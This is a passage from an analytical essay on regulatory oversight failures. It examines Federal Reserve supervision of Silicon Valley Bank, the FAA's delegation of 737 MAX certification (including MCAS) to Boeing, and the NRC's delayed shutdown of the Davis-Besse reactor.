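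An internal review can establish dates, documents and procedures, and the Federal Reserve's is more credible because it embarrassed the Federal Reserve itself. The Federal Reserve also took the unusual step of releasing many confidential letters and examination reports, so others could check parts of the story. The review is weaker evidence of motives. Barr had an interest in blaming his predecessor's policies, and the staff he relied on had an interest in saying that those policies had limited what they could do. Hindsight also made the fatal risks look more obvious than they had been.

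### The chief executive's seat

SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the San Francisco Fed's board of directors until the bank failed. Reserve Bank directors have no formal role in supervising banks, and the Federal Reserve, the OIG and GAO did not list influence by Becker among their findings. This is only mildly reassuring, because none of them had set out to investigate it. The OIG noted that its review did not serve "any investigatory purposes".

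There is better evidence that Becker tried to change the rules. According to Global Relay's *Regulators face questions over missed warning signs at Silicon Valley Bank*, he asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the size at which banks faced the heaviest requirements. Congress did so three years later, and SVB benefited directly. This partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since the industry's action and its purpose are on record. But many other midsize banks also stood to gain, and Becker's testimony alone does not show that he caused an appreciable part of the change.

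### Blaming the supervisors or the rules

Tarullo observes that after the failure, members of Congress, bank lobbyists and the agencies themselves all faulted supervision. A subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee (2023) held a hearing titled "A Failure of Supervision", where a witness from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents the largest banks, criticised SVB's supervisors. Banks have a reason to blame supervision, because the alternative is higher capital and liquidity requirements for all of them.

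*How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors* (Feldberg, Mott and Cetina, 2025) faults the rules, which did leave large gaps. SVB could ignore most of the fall in its bonds' value when it calculated its capital, so it looked comfortably solvent and its capital never fell to the thresholds that force supervisors to act. Until December 2022 it was also exempt from the standard requirement that large banks hold enough liquid assets for a 30-day run. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* objected that the Federal Reserve blamed the 2018 law and overlooked its own interest rate increases. Those increases did cause the losses, but banks and their supervisors are supposed to prepare for changes in interest rates.

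Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on supervision until 2017 and so is not a neutral judge of what came later, describes an episode that should trouble both sides. From July 2022 SVB had to hold enough liquid assets to pass its own stress test, and it failed the test that month. Its supervisors seem to have accepted the managers' argument that the shortfall was merely "operational", and they took no action. They were also slow to react when SVB changed its risk models' assumptions in response to bad results. A stricter liquidity rule would have set the assumptions for the bank and left less to argue about, but supervisors would still have had to enforce it.

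GAO looked for the cause of the delay in the Federal Reserve's instructions to examiners, which list ten factors to weigh before escalating, including the number of open findings, but do not specify how many are too many. SVB had three times as many open findings as the average bank in its group. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that they had left the criteria open so that examiners could respond to each bank's circumstances, and that firmer criteria could hinder their response to new risks. They nevertheless accepted GAO's recommendation to write clearer, measurable criteria. In a second report, in November 2024, GAO added that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standards for governance and risk management, and that this might have contributed to the delay.

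Clearer instructions would probably help, though perhaps less than GAO hoped, because most of the SVB examiners it interviewed thought the existing instructions were clear and easy to apply. The FDIC was also slow to escalate at Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB. It lowered Signature's liquidity rating to 3 in its 2019 examination cycle, three years before SVB's overall downgrade, but took no enforcement action until the day before the bank failed. In August 2023, the FDIC began requiring examiners to consider escalation whenever a serious finding remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to escalate. Under a similar rule, SVB's supervisors would have had to explain in late 2022 why the liquidity findings of November 2021 had not led to enforcement.

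### Fewer examiners and narrower findings

Since 2025, President Trump's appointees have shifted bank supervision toward what Tarullo describes as a light touch. He cites an October 2025 report that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30 percent. The staff had already shrunk by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published new operating principles for supervision, which direct examiners toward material financial risks and away from processes and paperwork. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, took a similar step in October 2025, when they proposed to limit matters requiring attention to violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances.

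SVB is a good argument for this change. Its examiners wrote many findings about access controls and audit procedures while the bank's bonds lost value, and the internal review concluded that supervisors had focused too much on oversight requirements and too little on the underlying risks. A bank with 31 open findings may also have trouble telling which of them could make it fail.

The objection is that poor management often shows up before financial damage does. In autumn 2021 SVB was reporting record earnings and had plenty of capital. An examiner who had to show that SVB's weak stress tests could do material harm would have faced much the same demand for proof that delayed the downgrade. The team that first saw how badly SVB was run was also larger and more specialised than the one before it, which is a reason to be wary of deep staff cuts.

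In March 2026 the three banking agencies proposed capital rules that would make more banks count falling bond prices against their capital, which may close one of the gaps in the rules. Tarullo still considers the proposal much friendlier to banks than an abandoned 2023 version. He expects supervision to fail when its leaders hold examiners back, but he thinks it is also prone to serious failures when they want it to be strict, because outsiders cannot easily monitor it and attempts to standardise it discourage examiners from using their judgement.

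## Certification work delegated to Boeing

Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were public employees who read the bank's papers themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every American airliner before it goes into use, keeps a permanent office to oversee Boeing, but it lets Boeing employees make most of the findings that a new Boeing aircraft meets the safety rules.

This arrangement became a public controversy because of the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed after leaving Jakarta in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. On both flights, a faulty sensor activated flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

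Most of the detail comes from two investigations. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel convened by the FAA with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

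### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

In certification, a manufacturer must show that its design complies with the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The FAA can delegate that finding to someone at the manufacturer. It has done this for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do it too, because the manufacturer's engineers know the product best.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to do certification work. Some of them worked for manufacturers, and each dealt regularly with a particular contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which was fully running by 2009. Under this programme the FAA authorised companies rather than individual engineers, and an experienced company could appoint its own representatives with little involvement from the agency. Boeing had about 1,500 of these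 "authorized representatives", as they were then called, and it paid and supervised them. Boeing managers and advisers also acted as intermediaries between them and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes an engineer who had worked under both the old and new systems. The engineer told The Seattle Times that under the old system "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't make decisions as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

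The FAA meant to delegate the approval of well-understood, low-risk designs and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. But in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. On the MAX, the FAA went from delegating 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft. It also let Boeing approve many of the certification plans, a practice the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not think was common at other manufacturers.

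The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, according to the review. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior, so there was one engineer for about every 62 representatives. These engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had not delegated. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes, and some of these staff were new and had little certification experience.

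A small office could in principle oversee 1,500 people if they were free to speak up. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, however, 39 percent of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", and about 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA could dismiss a representative who served the company instead of the agency, but it seldom did. In one case under the older system, the FAA took more than three years from its first concerns about an engineer to decide not to renew his appointment.

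### How Boeing described MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail that tilts the aircraft up or down, without any command from the pilots. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down.

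The 737 already had an automatic system called Speed Trim that moved the stabiliser. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, while still calling it MCAS among themselves. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasised that the function was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One aim of the programme was to avoid requiring pilots to train in a simulator.

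A Boeing representative whose job was to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the representative told the agency about it. A Boeing lawyer wrote to the committee in September 2020 that people at the meeting had simply decided to keep the name MCAS. That account omits what they decided to tell outsiders.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered MCAS new because it differed in important ways from an earlier version on a military tanker based on the 767. Boeing's engineers may have sincerely thought otherwise, partly because that version was already flying. The review also found that the information Boeing submitted was scattered across many documents, most of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. Some FAA staff may have had briefings on MCAS, but the agency's engineers could not have learned from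 the documents alone which signals the software used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA received a summary of the hazards too late to influence the design, and the details stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own engineers, but later delegated them to Boeing. The review could not tell how the FAA's Boeing office chose which items to look at, whereas some foreign regulators publish criteria such as novelty and past experience. Under such criteria, the description of MCAS as part of an existing system would have mattered a great deal.

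### The redesign of 2016

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, it decided that the MAX also needed MCAS at low speed, where the nose tended to pitch up as the aircraft approached a stall. In March 2016, the programme's general manager and its chief engineer approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed.

Boeing did not update its safety assessment after extending the software to low speeds, because it considered high speed the critical case. It also assumed that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would rebalance the aircraft after each. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk analysis of the later versions of the software, including the one the FAA certified.

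Boeing's analysis of sensor failures had a similar gap. It covered the case where one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working while the other gave false readings, and rated that combination catastrophic. Because that was already the worst rating, Boeing did not revise the analysis when it introduced MCAS, and never examined what false readings from one sensor alone could do with the new system. Such readings triggered MCAS on both accident flights. Boeing did not have to submit the analysis, an internal document, to the FAA.

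Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA group that dealt with pilot training agreed, unaware that the system had just become more powerful. Boeing also failed to update the certification plans or notify the FAA office that oversaw the company. The group and the office both learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with its request about the manual.

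### Concerns that stayed inside the company

Boeing's representatives noticed the most important weaknesses. In December 2015, one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. Colleagues largely dismissed the question, and the FAA never heard about it.

In June 2016, a Boeing test pilot had trouble balancing the aircraft because MCAS kept activating. A representative asked what repeated activation would mean for airline pilots. Boeing reviewed the matter, made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". Again, nobody told the FAA. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The FAA's later summary of its MAX review listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues (FAA, 2021).

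Four representatives also knew that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a result the pilot judged "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing was relying on the crew's reaction as its main protection against an MCAS fault, so the result deserved more tests and the FAA's attention, even though one pilot's slow response proves little about pilots in general.

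In most of these cases, no rule required the representatives to tell the FAA, and Boeing's procedures discouraged it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that a representative with a question first had to try to settle it inside Boeing's certification unit. Representatives could contact the FAA directly only on technical points about an agreed method of showing compliance, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. A representative who was worried about a design but could not point to a rule it broke had no obvious way to tell the agency.

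### Concealment, lost expertise and deference

The strongest evidence that Boeing concealed information comes from the 2013 meeting, whose minutes record what Boeing would tell outsiders and why. Boeing could have failed to report the redesign through carelessness, although the effect was the same. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the technical review had found Boeing withheld key information from pilots and regulators. The review's own summary is more cautious and mostly describes outdated documents and poor communication.

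Better disclosure might not have been enough, because the FAA was short of people who could use it. The review found that some of the FAA's engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the MAX, and that the agency had very few specialists in how people interact with machines. Delegation probably made this worse, since engineers who do not examine a system have little chance to learn how it works. The Department of Transportation inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021) also blamed the agency's guidance and processes. It concluded that their limitations had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

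The FAA had been warned several times. In 2011 the inspector general found that some FAA offices were not dealing effectively with representatives who performed poorly. In 2015 he reported that the FAA had no sound way of deciding how many staff it needed for oversight, and that its inspections often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious risks. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions told it that its Boeing office was "focused on meeting Boeing certification needs". They also objected to a reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent. The unions had jobs to protect, but they were right about the weakness of relying on later audits, because many aircraft may already be carrying passengers by the time an audit finds an unsafe design.

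FAA managers' deference to Boeing is a separate issue, and most of the evidence for it does not concern MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that managers overruled the agency's specialists and sided with Boeing over the MAX's rudder cable and the 787's lightning protection. In both cases, the specialists thought the design was unsafe or did not comply with the rules. A manager may have good reason to overrule a specialist, who sees only one part of an aircraft, but several career officials gave the committee examples of managers doing so at Boeing's urging.

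The FAA also let Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first and has been common on newly certified aircraft since 1982. Boeing argued that installing it on the MAX would be impractical and expensive. The rules allow the FAA to grant such exceptions for a new version of an old design, though the system might have reduced the confusion on the accident flights.

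A 2015 settlement looks more like forbearance. Boeing paid $12 million to close 13 enforcement cases, many of them about its failure to fix known problems. It agreed that the two people in charge of its representatives would no longer advocate for the company, and it faced up to $24 million more in penalties if it broke the agreement. According to The Washington Post, Boeing had missed some of its obligations by June 2019, and the FAA had chosen not to seek the additional penalties. Even the full $36 million would have been only about 0.2% of Boeing's 2018 gross profit of nearly $20 billion.

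The House committee described the whole case as regulatory capture. That description fits the decisions to overrule specialists better than it fits the handling of MCAS, because officials who did not know what the software was capable of could hardly have chosen to be lenient with Boeing about it.

### What FAA staff said

Between October 2019 and February 2020, the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 percent of those who replied thought outside pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions, and 54 percent thought the agency delegated inappropriately. Across all respondents, 49 percent thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent gave fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report them.

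Only 1,814 of 7,147 staff, about a quarter, answered the survey, and they did so while the MAX was grounded and the FAA was under heavy criticism. Unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. MITRE also interviewed executives and union leaders and held 25 focus groups in six cities, where many participants shared the worry about delegation.

About 71 percent of respondents thought their immediate manager supported safety, and 69 percent felt comfortable reporting a problem. The complaints were mostly about senior leaders. One employee wrote that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". This matches the cases in which managers overruled specialists, and it suggests that rotating or retraining the engineers who deal with Boeing every day would leave much of the problem unsolved.

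### The defence of delegation

After the crashes, the Transportation Department appointed a special committee to review how the FAA certifies aircraft. In its January 2020 report, the committee defended delegation, arguing that the agency could not staff all the work itself and that the system had a good safety record.

American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. This good record excludes both MAX crashes, because they happened to foreign airlines. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head was still telling foreign regulators that there had been one fatality in ten years. The record is also weak evidence about Organization Designation Authorization, because most of the aircraft flying in those years were certified before the programme existed. The House committee names two Boeing models developed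 under the programme, the 787 and the MAX, and the FAA had to ground both.

The staffing argument is stronger. The FAA could not have replaced 1,500 Boeing engineers with its own and would have struggled to match their knowledge of the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety, as long as the agency stays engaged and oversees it properly. The MCAS case partly supports this, because Boeing's own representatives noticed the reliance on one sensor and the repeated activation. They had the expertise but lacked a safe and simple way to take a concern outside the company.

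A shortage of staff justifies delegating routine work so that the agency's engineers have time for new and dangerous features. But on the MAX, the FAA also delegated the MCAS safety documents to Boeing. According to the review, Boeing would probably have had to make the design safer if the agency had been involved. That is likely but not certain, because the FAA's own reviewers had failed to notice that Boeing's safety assessment for the 787 ignored the worst effects of a battery fire. The FAA grounded the 787 in 2013 after battery fires.

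### Reforms and the door-plug accident

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Since January 2022, it has required the FAA to approve each new representative a manufacturer selects. The act protects representatives' direct contact with FAA staff, penalises managers who interfere with representatives' work, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it can delegate findings on a critical design feature.

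These provisions address much of what went wrong with MCAS. They would have required Boeing to disclose more and the FAA to examine the assumption that pilots could cope with a false activation. But representatives still work for the manufacturer, and two months after the act passed, the inspector general was unconvinced that the FAA could identify the next serious risk at Boeing. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes his conclusion that "much work remains". The FAA accepted all 14 of his recommendations.

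The act also called for an expert panel to examine the safety culture of manufacturers with delegated powers. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, which left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. However, managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. The panel also found a disconnect on safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company.

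By then there had been another accident. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing factory workers had removed the plug for a nearby repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately. It listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance and auditing as a contributing cause, because the agency had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with how it removed parts and recorded the work.

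The accident is weak evidence about whether the 2020 act works, because the fault lay in how Boeing built one aircraft and the act mainly concerns how the FAA approves designs. It does suggest that taking work back from Boeing's representatives is not enough. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAXs, and FAA inspectors were issuing them when this aircraft left the factory. A final inspection could hardly have revealed bolts missing behind a finished cabin wall, so the FAA needed to notice the pattern of poor records months earlier.

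After the accident the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAXs a month and put more inspectors in its factories. In 2025 it began to relax its controls. It renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June. In September it allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates again for some MAXs and 787s, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 a month. The agency said that sharing the certification work would free its inspectors to watch more of the production process.

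That is a sensible use of inspectors if they do spend the time on the factory floor. Alternating weeks also lets the FAA compare the faults its own staff find with those Boeing's representatives find on similar aircraft. If the representatives regularly found fewer, the agency would have reason to suspect they were under pressure. The FAA had no such comparison for MCAS, because once it had delegated the safety documents, nobody outside Boeing was checking the same work.

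## Proof demanded before a shutdown at Davis-Besse

The FAA certified the 737 MAX without understanding its flight-control software, but NRC staff understood more about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In the autumn of 2001 they suspected, correctly, that the reactor was leaking, and they drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. The NRC let it run until February 2002. After the shutdown, the plant's operator found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

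### What the vessel head holds back

The reactor's fuel sits in a steel vessel filled with water at about 600 degrees Fahrenheit and more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The lid, called the vessel head, is about 6 inches of carbon steel lined with about 3/16 of an inch of stainless steel. Sixty-nine vertical tubes, called nozzles, pass through it, and most of them hold the control rods that can stop the nuclear reaction. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction but corrodes carbon steel.

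A crack along the length of a nozzle lets water seep out. A crack around its circumference is more dangerous, because the nozzle can break and the pressure can shoot it out of the head. Cooling water would then escape through the hole. Emergency pumps should replace the lost water, but if they failed, the fuel would probably melt. In early 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found circumferential cracks in the plant's nozzles.

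### From request to compromise

On 3 August 2001 the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 American reactors of this general type. It asked those with the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspection required shutting down the reactor. The NRC's Inspector General reconstructed what followed in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002).

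FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, replied on 4 September that it would inspect during its next refuelling, due to start on 30 March 2002. It relied largely on its inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000, but NRC staff found its photographs too poor to support the case. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (2002), a hostile analysis that quotes many internal NRC records, reports that those inspections covered 94, 72 and 65 percent of the nozzles. All three missed the same four nozzles at the top of the head.

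By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 reactors without an agreed date. Operators had found cracked nozzles at all six other reactors by the same manufacturer, and circumferential cracks at three of them. On 16 November Samuel Collins, the director of the NRC's reactor office, sent his superior a draft shutdown order with a memorandum calling it "unacceptable" to run the reactor past 31 December without an inspection. The agency's lawyers had no legal objection. The draft reached the commissioners on 21 November.

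About six days later, on Collins's instructions, a senior manager told FirstEnergy's president about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to avert it. On 28 November FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, which it said was the earliest date it could get replacement fuel. Until then it would run the reactor 7 degrees cooler, put off maintenance on safety equipment and assign an operator to emergency cooling.

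Between 12 and 16 NRC staff debated the offer that day and voted twice. A manager first asked them to choose between the offer and the order, and three chose the order. He then asked whether a nozzle was likely to break loose, or another serious event to occur, before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was unlikely. Collins accepted the offer on 29 November. The next day his staff told the commissioners' assistants that four of the five safety principles in the guidance they were using had not been explicitly met.

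Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002, six weeks earlier than FirstEnergy had originally wanted. On 7 March FirstEnergy discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor head, beside one of the cracked nozzles. Only the head's thin lining remained there, and it had bulged and cracked under pressure it was not designed to hold. The NRC later estimated, with much uncertainty, that the head would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

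### What the NRC already knew

Resident inspectors had seen many of the symptoms, which GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes. Until mid-1998, the plant lost no more than about 0.06 gallons of reactor water a minute from sources that FirstEnergy could not identify. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8 gallons. FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the rate fell only to between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons. The NRC did not pursue the remaining increase because its limit was 1 gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of that limit.

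Boric acid was also spreading through the building around the reactor. Workers seldom had to clean the air coolers before 1998, but cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times and collected particles of rust. NRC inspectors noted these problems in their 1999 reports and called them a "distraction to plant personnel".

A FirstEnergy official says that during the refuelling in spring 2000 he showed one of the resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. The inspector did not remember them. He told GAO that he would not have thought them significant and would have assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head before restarting. FirstEnergy recorded that it had cleaned the head, but it had left some of the acid in place.

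Specialists elsewhere in the NRC might have recognised these signs. An internal 1994 memorandum had concluded that a leak through a cracked nozzle could corrode the head, but that the corrosion would probably not become dangerous for at least six years. But the regional inspector who oversaw FirstEnergy's work on the head in 2000 did not know of the agency's own notices about boric acid. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected Davis-Besse less. New rules in 2000 kept minor problems, including leaks below the limit, out of inspection reports.

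The NRC's failure to find the corrosion looks more like incompetence than forbearance, since nobody there seems to have noticed it and chosen to tolerate it. The decision about the cracks is harder to excuse as incompetence, because the staff had identified the danger and written the order.

### Five findings and the chairman's reply

The Inspector General examined only the November decision and left the corrosion to other investigations. In January 2003 the NRC's chairman, Meserve, responded to the Inspector General's five findings on behalf of the whole Commission. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), he accepted part of one finding and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

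The Inspector General found that a wish to save FirstEnergy money drove the delay "in large part". Collins had told him that the staff could properly consider an operator's costs so long as safety came first. Meserve replied that the staff had done this, because they had unanimously found no significant safety concern.

That unanimity is less impressive than it sounds, because it was on the narrower question and came after three people had voted for the order. Those three told Collins, however, that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent. The length of the delay also suited FirstEnergy's fuel delivery, but there were practical reasons to wait. One engineer thought there were only two sets of the inspection equipment in the country, so the plant might have stood idle for weeks until one was free. An official in the Inspector General's office told the trade magazine ENR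 that the report contained no accusation that staff had sacrificed safety or given cost too much weight. The evidence shows that cost influenced the date, but not that staff knowingly accepted a danger to save the company money.

The Inspector General found that the staff had chosen the 31 December deadline for convenience and then could not defend it. Commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be safe that day and unsafe on 5 January. Meserve correctly answered that the bulletin had always allowed a later date if the operator could justify it. But the assistants' question was a poor test. When a risk builds up gradually, no single day is much worse than the one before, so the same question could be used to reject any deadline. The draft order was based on the lack of an adequate inspection, a reason that would still have applied on 5 January.

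Federal regulations allow the NRC to act when it lacks "reasonable assurance" that a plant is safe. But many staff told the Inspector General that they were unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation, and he concluded that the agency had informally adopted that standard. Collins told him that writing an order without being certain that there were cracks raised a legal issue. Another official said that the agency wanted a "guaranteed win" if an operator went to court.

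Meserve said that the Inspector General had confused two kinds of order. An order based on a breach of the plant's licence would have required a known leak, but the draft was based on a lack of assurance and did not require that proof. This describes the draft convincingly, but it does not explain why so many of the staff talked as if they needed proof. GAO later reached the same conclusion as the Inspector General. The fear of litigation was also misplaced, because FirstEnergy's president had told Collins that the plant would stop voluntarily if NRC staff remained unconvinced. He said a telephone call would have been enough.

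Collins told the Inspector General that he had not been prepared to issue the shutdown order when he sent it up, because he thought he lacked a regulatory basis. He had written the opposite in his own memorandum. Meserve replied that no senior colleague remembered Collins raising such doubts, and that the NRC would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. This reply defends the agency by making Collins's account harder to believe. Either he kept a serious doubt from the commissioners or he described his position differently afterwards.

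The Inspector General found no list of who attended the staff meeting, no record of the votes and no written analysis of FirstEnergy's offer. The NRC did not write down its reasons until December 2002, a year late and nine months after the cavity was discovered. Meserve accepted this criticism and ordered changes. He thought it unimportant that the NRC had misunderstood one part of the offer, which was to assign an operator to emergency cooling. Resident inspectors had learned within days that FirstEnergy meant this operator to keep his other duties.

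Meserve complained more broadly that critics were judging the decision by a cavity nobody had known about. The inspection found cracks in five nozzles, and the only circumferential one was 1.18 inches long and did not go all the way through. That was within what the staff had predicted, which is fair evidence that they understood this kind of cracking. But the absence of an accident at one reactor is little evidence about a risk they had put at a fraction of a percent. The inspection also found nine cracks that went through the nozzle wall and could leak. The licence allowed no such leaks, so the staff had also been right about the probable violation.

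### The risk estimate

GAO asked three academic consultants to examine the NRC's calculation. The NRC estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a loss of cooling water. It used FirstEnergy's estimate that such an accident would have about a 1 in 370 chance of damaging the core. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 18,500 chance of core damage per year. For the seven extra weeks, the NRC's estimate was about 1 in 200,000, although scaling the annual figure to that period gives about 1 in 140,000.

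These numbers exceeded the NRC's own guidelines. The agency generally refused permanent changes to a plant that raised the annual risk of core damage by more than 1 in 100,000, and the cracks raised it by more than five times that amount. The plant's normal risk was between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 15,150 a year, so the cracks roughly doubled it. For relaxing the technical limits in a licence, the suggested maximum added probability of core damage was 1 in 2 million, a tenth of the NRC's estimate for the seven weeks.

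NRC officials said the delay was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks elsewhere. They also disputed which figure they had used, but GAO found no record to support them. GAO's consultants suspected that some staff had confused an annual frequency with the probability over seven weeks. The mistake would have mattered because a frequency of 1 in 200,000 a year would have fallen in the range where the NRC would consider approving a permanent change.

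The estimate was probably too low as well. It covered only circumferential cracks and left out corrosion, which the consultants thought the NRC should have anticipated from experience in France and from published tests. They also criticised the estimate for not allowing for uncertainty. According to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, the staff showed the commissioners' assistants a slide on which the added annual risk, without FirstEnergy's measures, ranged from about 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 7,700.

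FirstEnergy's measures did not obviously make up for this, and one official described them to GAO as "window dressing". The company claimed that running the reactor cooler would cut the chance of core damage from a cracked nozzle by 16 percent. An NRC engineer calculated that the change would reduce a crack's growth around the nozzle by less than 2 degrees over two months, when some cracks at Oconee had reached about 165 degrees.

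The estimate was therefore not sound enough to justify the delay. Whether the NRC agreed to the delay because of the estimate is less clear, since some officials said they had relied on it and one said he had ignored it. GAO criticized how the NRC reached the decision but did not necessarily question the decision itself, given what the NRC knew and the absence of an accident.

### Who had to prove what

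In August the bulletin had put the burden on operators to inspect or explain why they did not need to. By late November the burden had shifted to NRC staff, who were struggling to explain why Davis-Besse should shut down by a particular day. They had learned nothing reassuring about the plant's nozzles since August, though none of the cracks reported from other plants had been immediately dangerous.

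A simple calculation shows how much the burden of proof mattered. Suppose the seven reactors by the same manufacturer were alike, and that before any inspections every possible rate of cracking was equally likely. Once six had been inspected and all six were cracked, the chance that the seventh was cracked too would be 7 in 8. That is well short of proof that Davis-Besse had cracks, and even further from assurance that it did not. The plant would therefore keep running if the NRC had to prove there were cracks, but would have to stop if the operator had to provide assurance that there were none. FirstEnergy's own analysis strengthened the case by estimating that between one and nine nozzles were leaking. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes an internal NRC message in which a FirstEnergy vice president conceded "a high likelihood" of leaks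 (NIRS).

GAO called the NRC's position a Catch-22. The NRC wanted proof before it would order a shutdown, but could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. FirstEnergy controlled nearly all the evidence, because it decided how thoroughly to clean and inspect the head. Its staff viewed the head through small openings in the structure above it, and for more than a decade the company had put off a modification that would have let them see more, mainly because of cost. An operator that doesn't look carefully is better protected than one that does under a standard of proof, but its neglect counts against it under a standard of assurance.

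The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in its 28 years, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. An inspector can see a sleeping operator while the reactor is running, but cracks under a layer of acid and insulation are much harder to confirm. A regulator that waits for similar proof will tend to act against visible misconduct and tolerate hidden damage. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners also gathered more evidence before a downgrade, but they could do so while the bank was open.

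A standard of assurance also has drawbacks. No operator can show that every part of a plant is sound, so a regulator could use the standard to stop any reactor it disliked. Inspections during a shutdown expose workers to radiation, and FirstEnergy warned that a shutdown might affect the winter electricity supply. The NRC should therefore have a specific reason to doubt a plant's safety before it requires the operator to prove the plant is safe. It had a very good reason at Davis-Besse, because six reactors of the same make had cracks.

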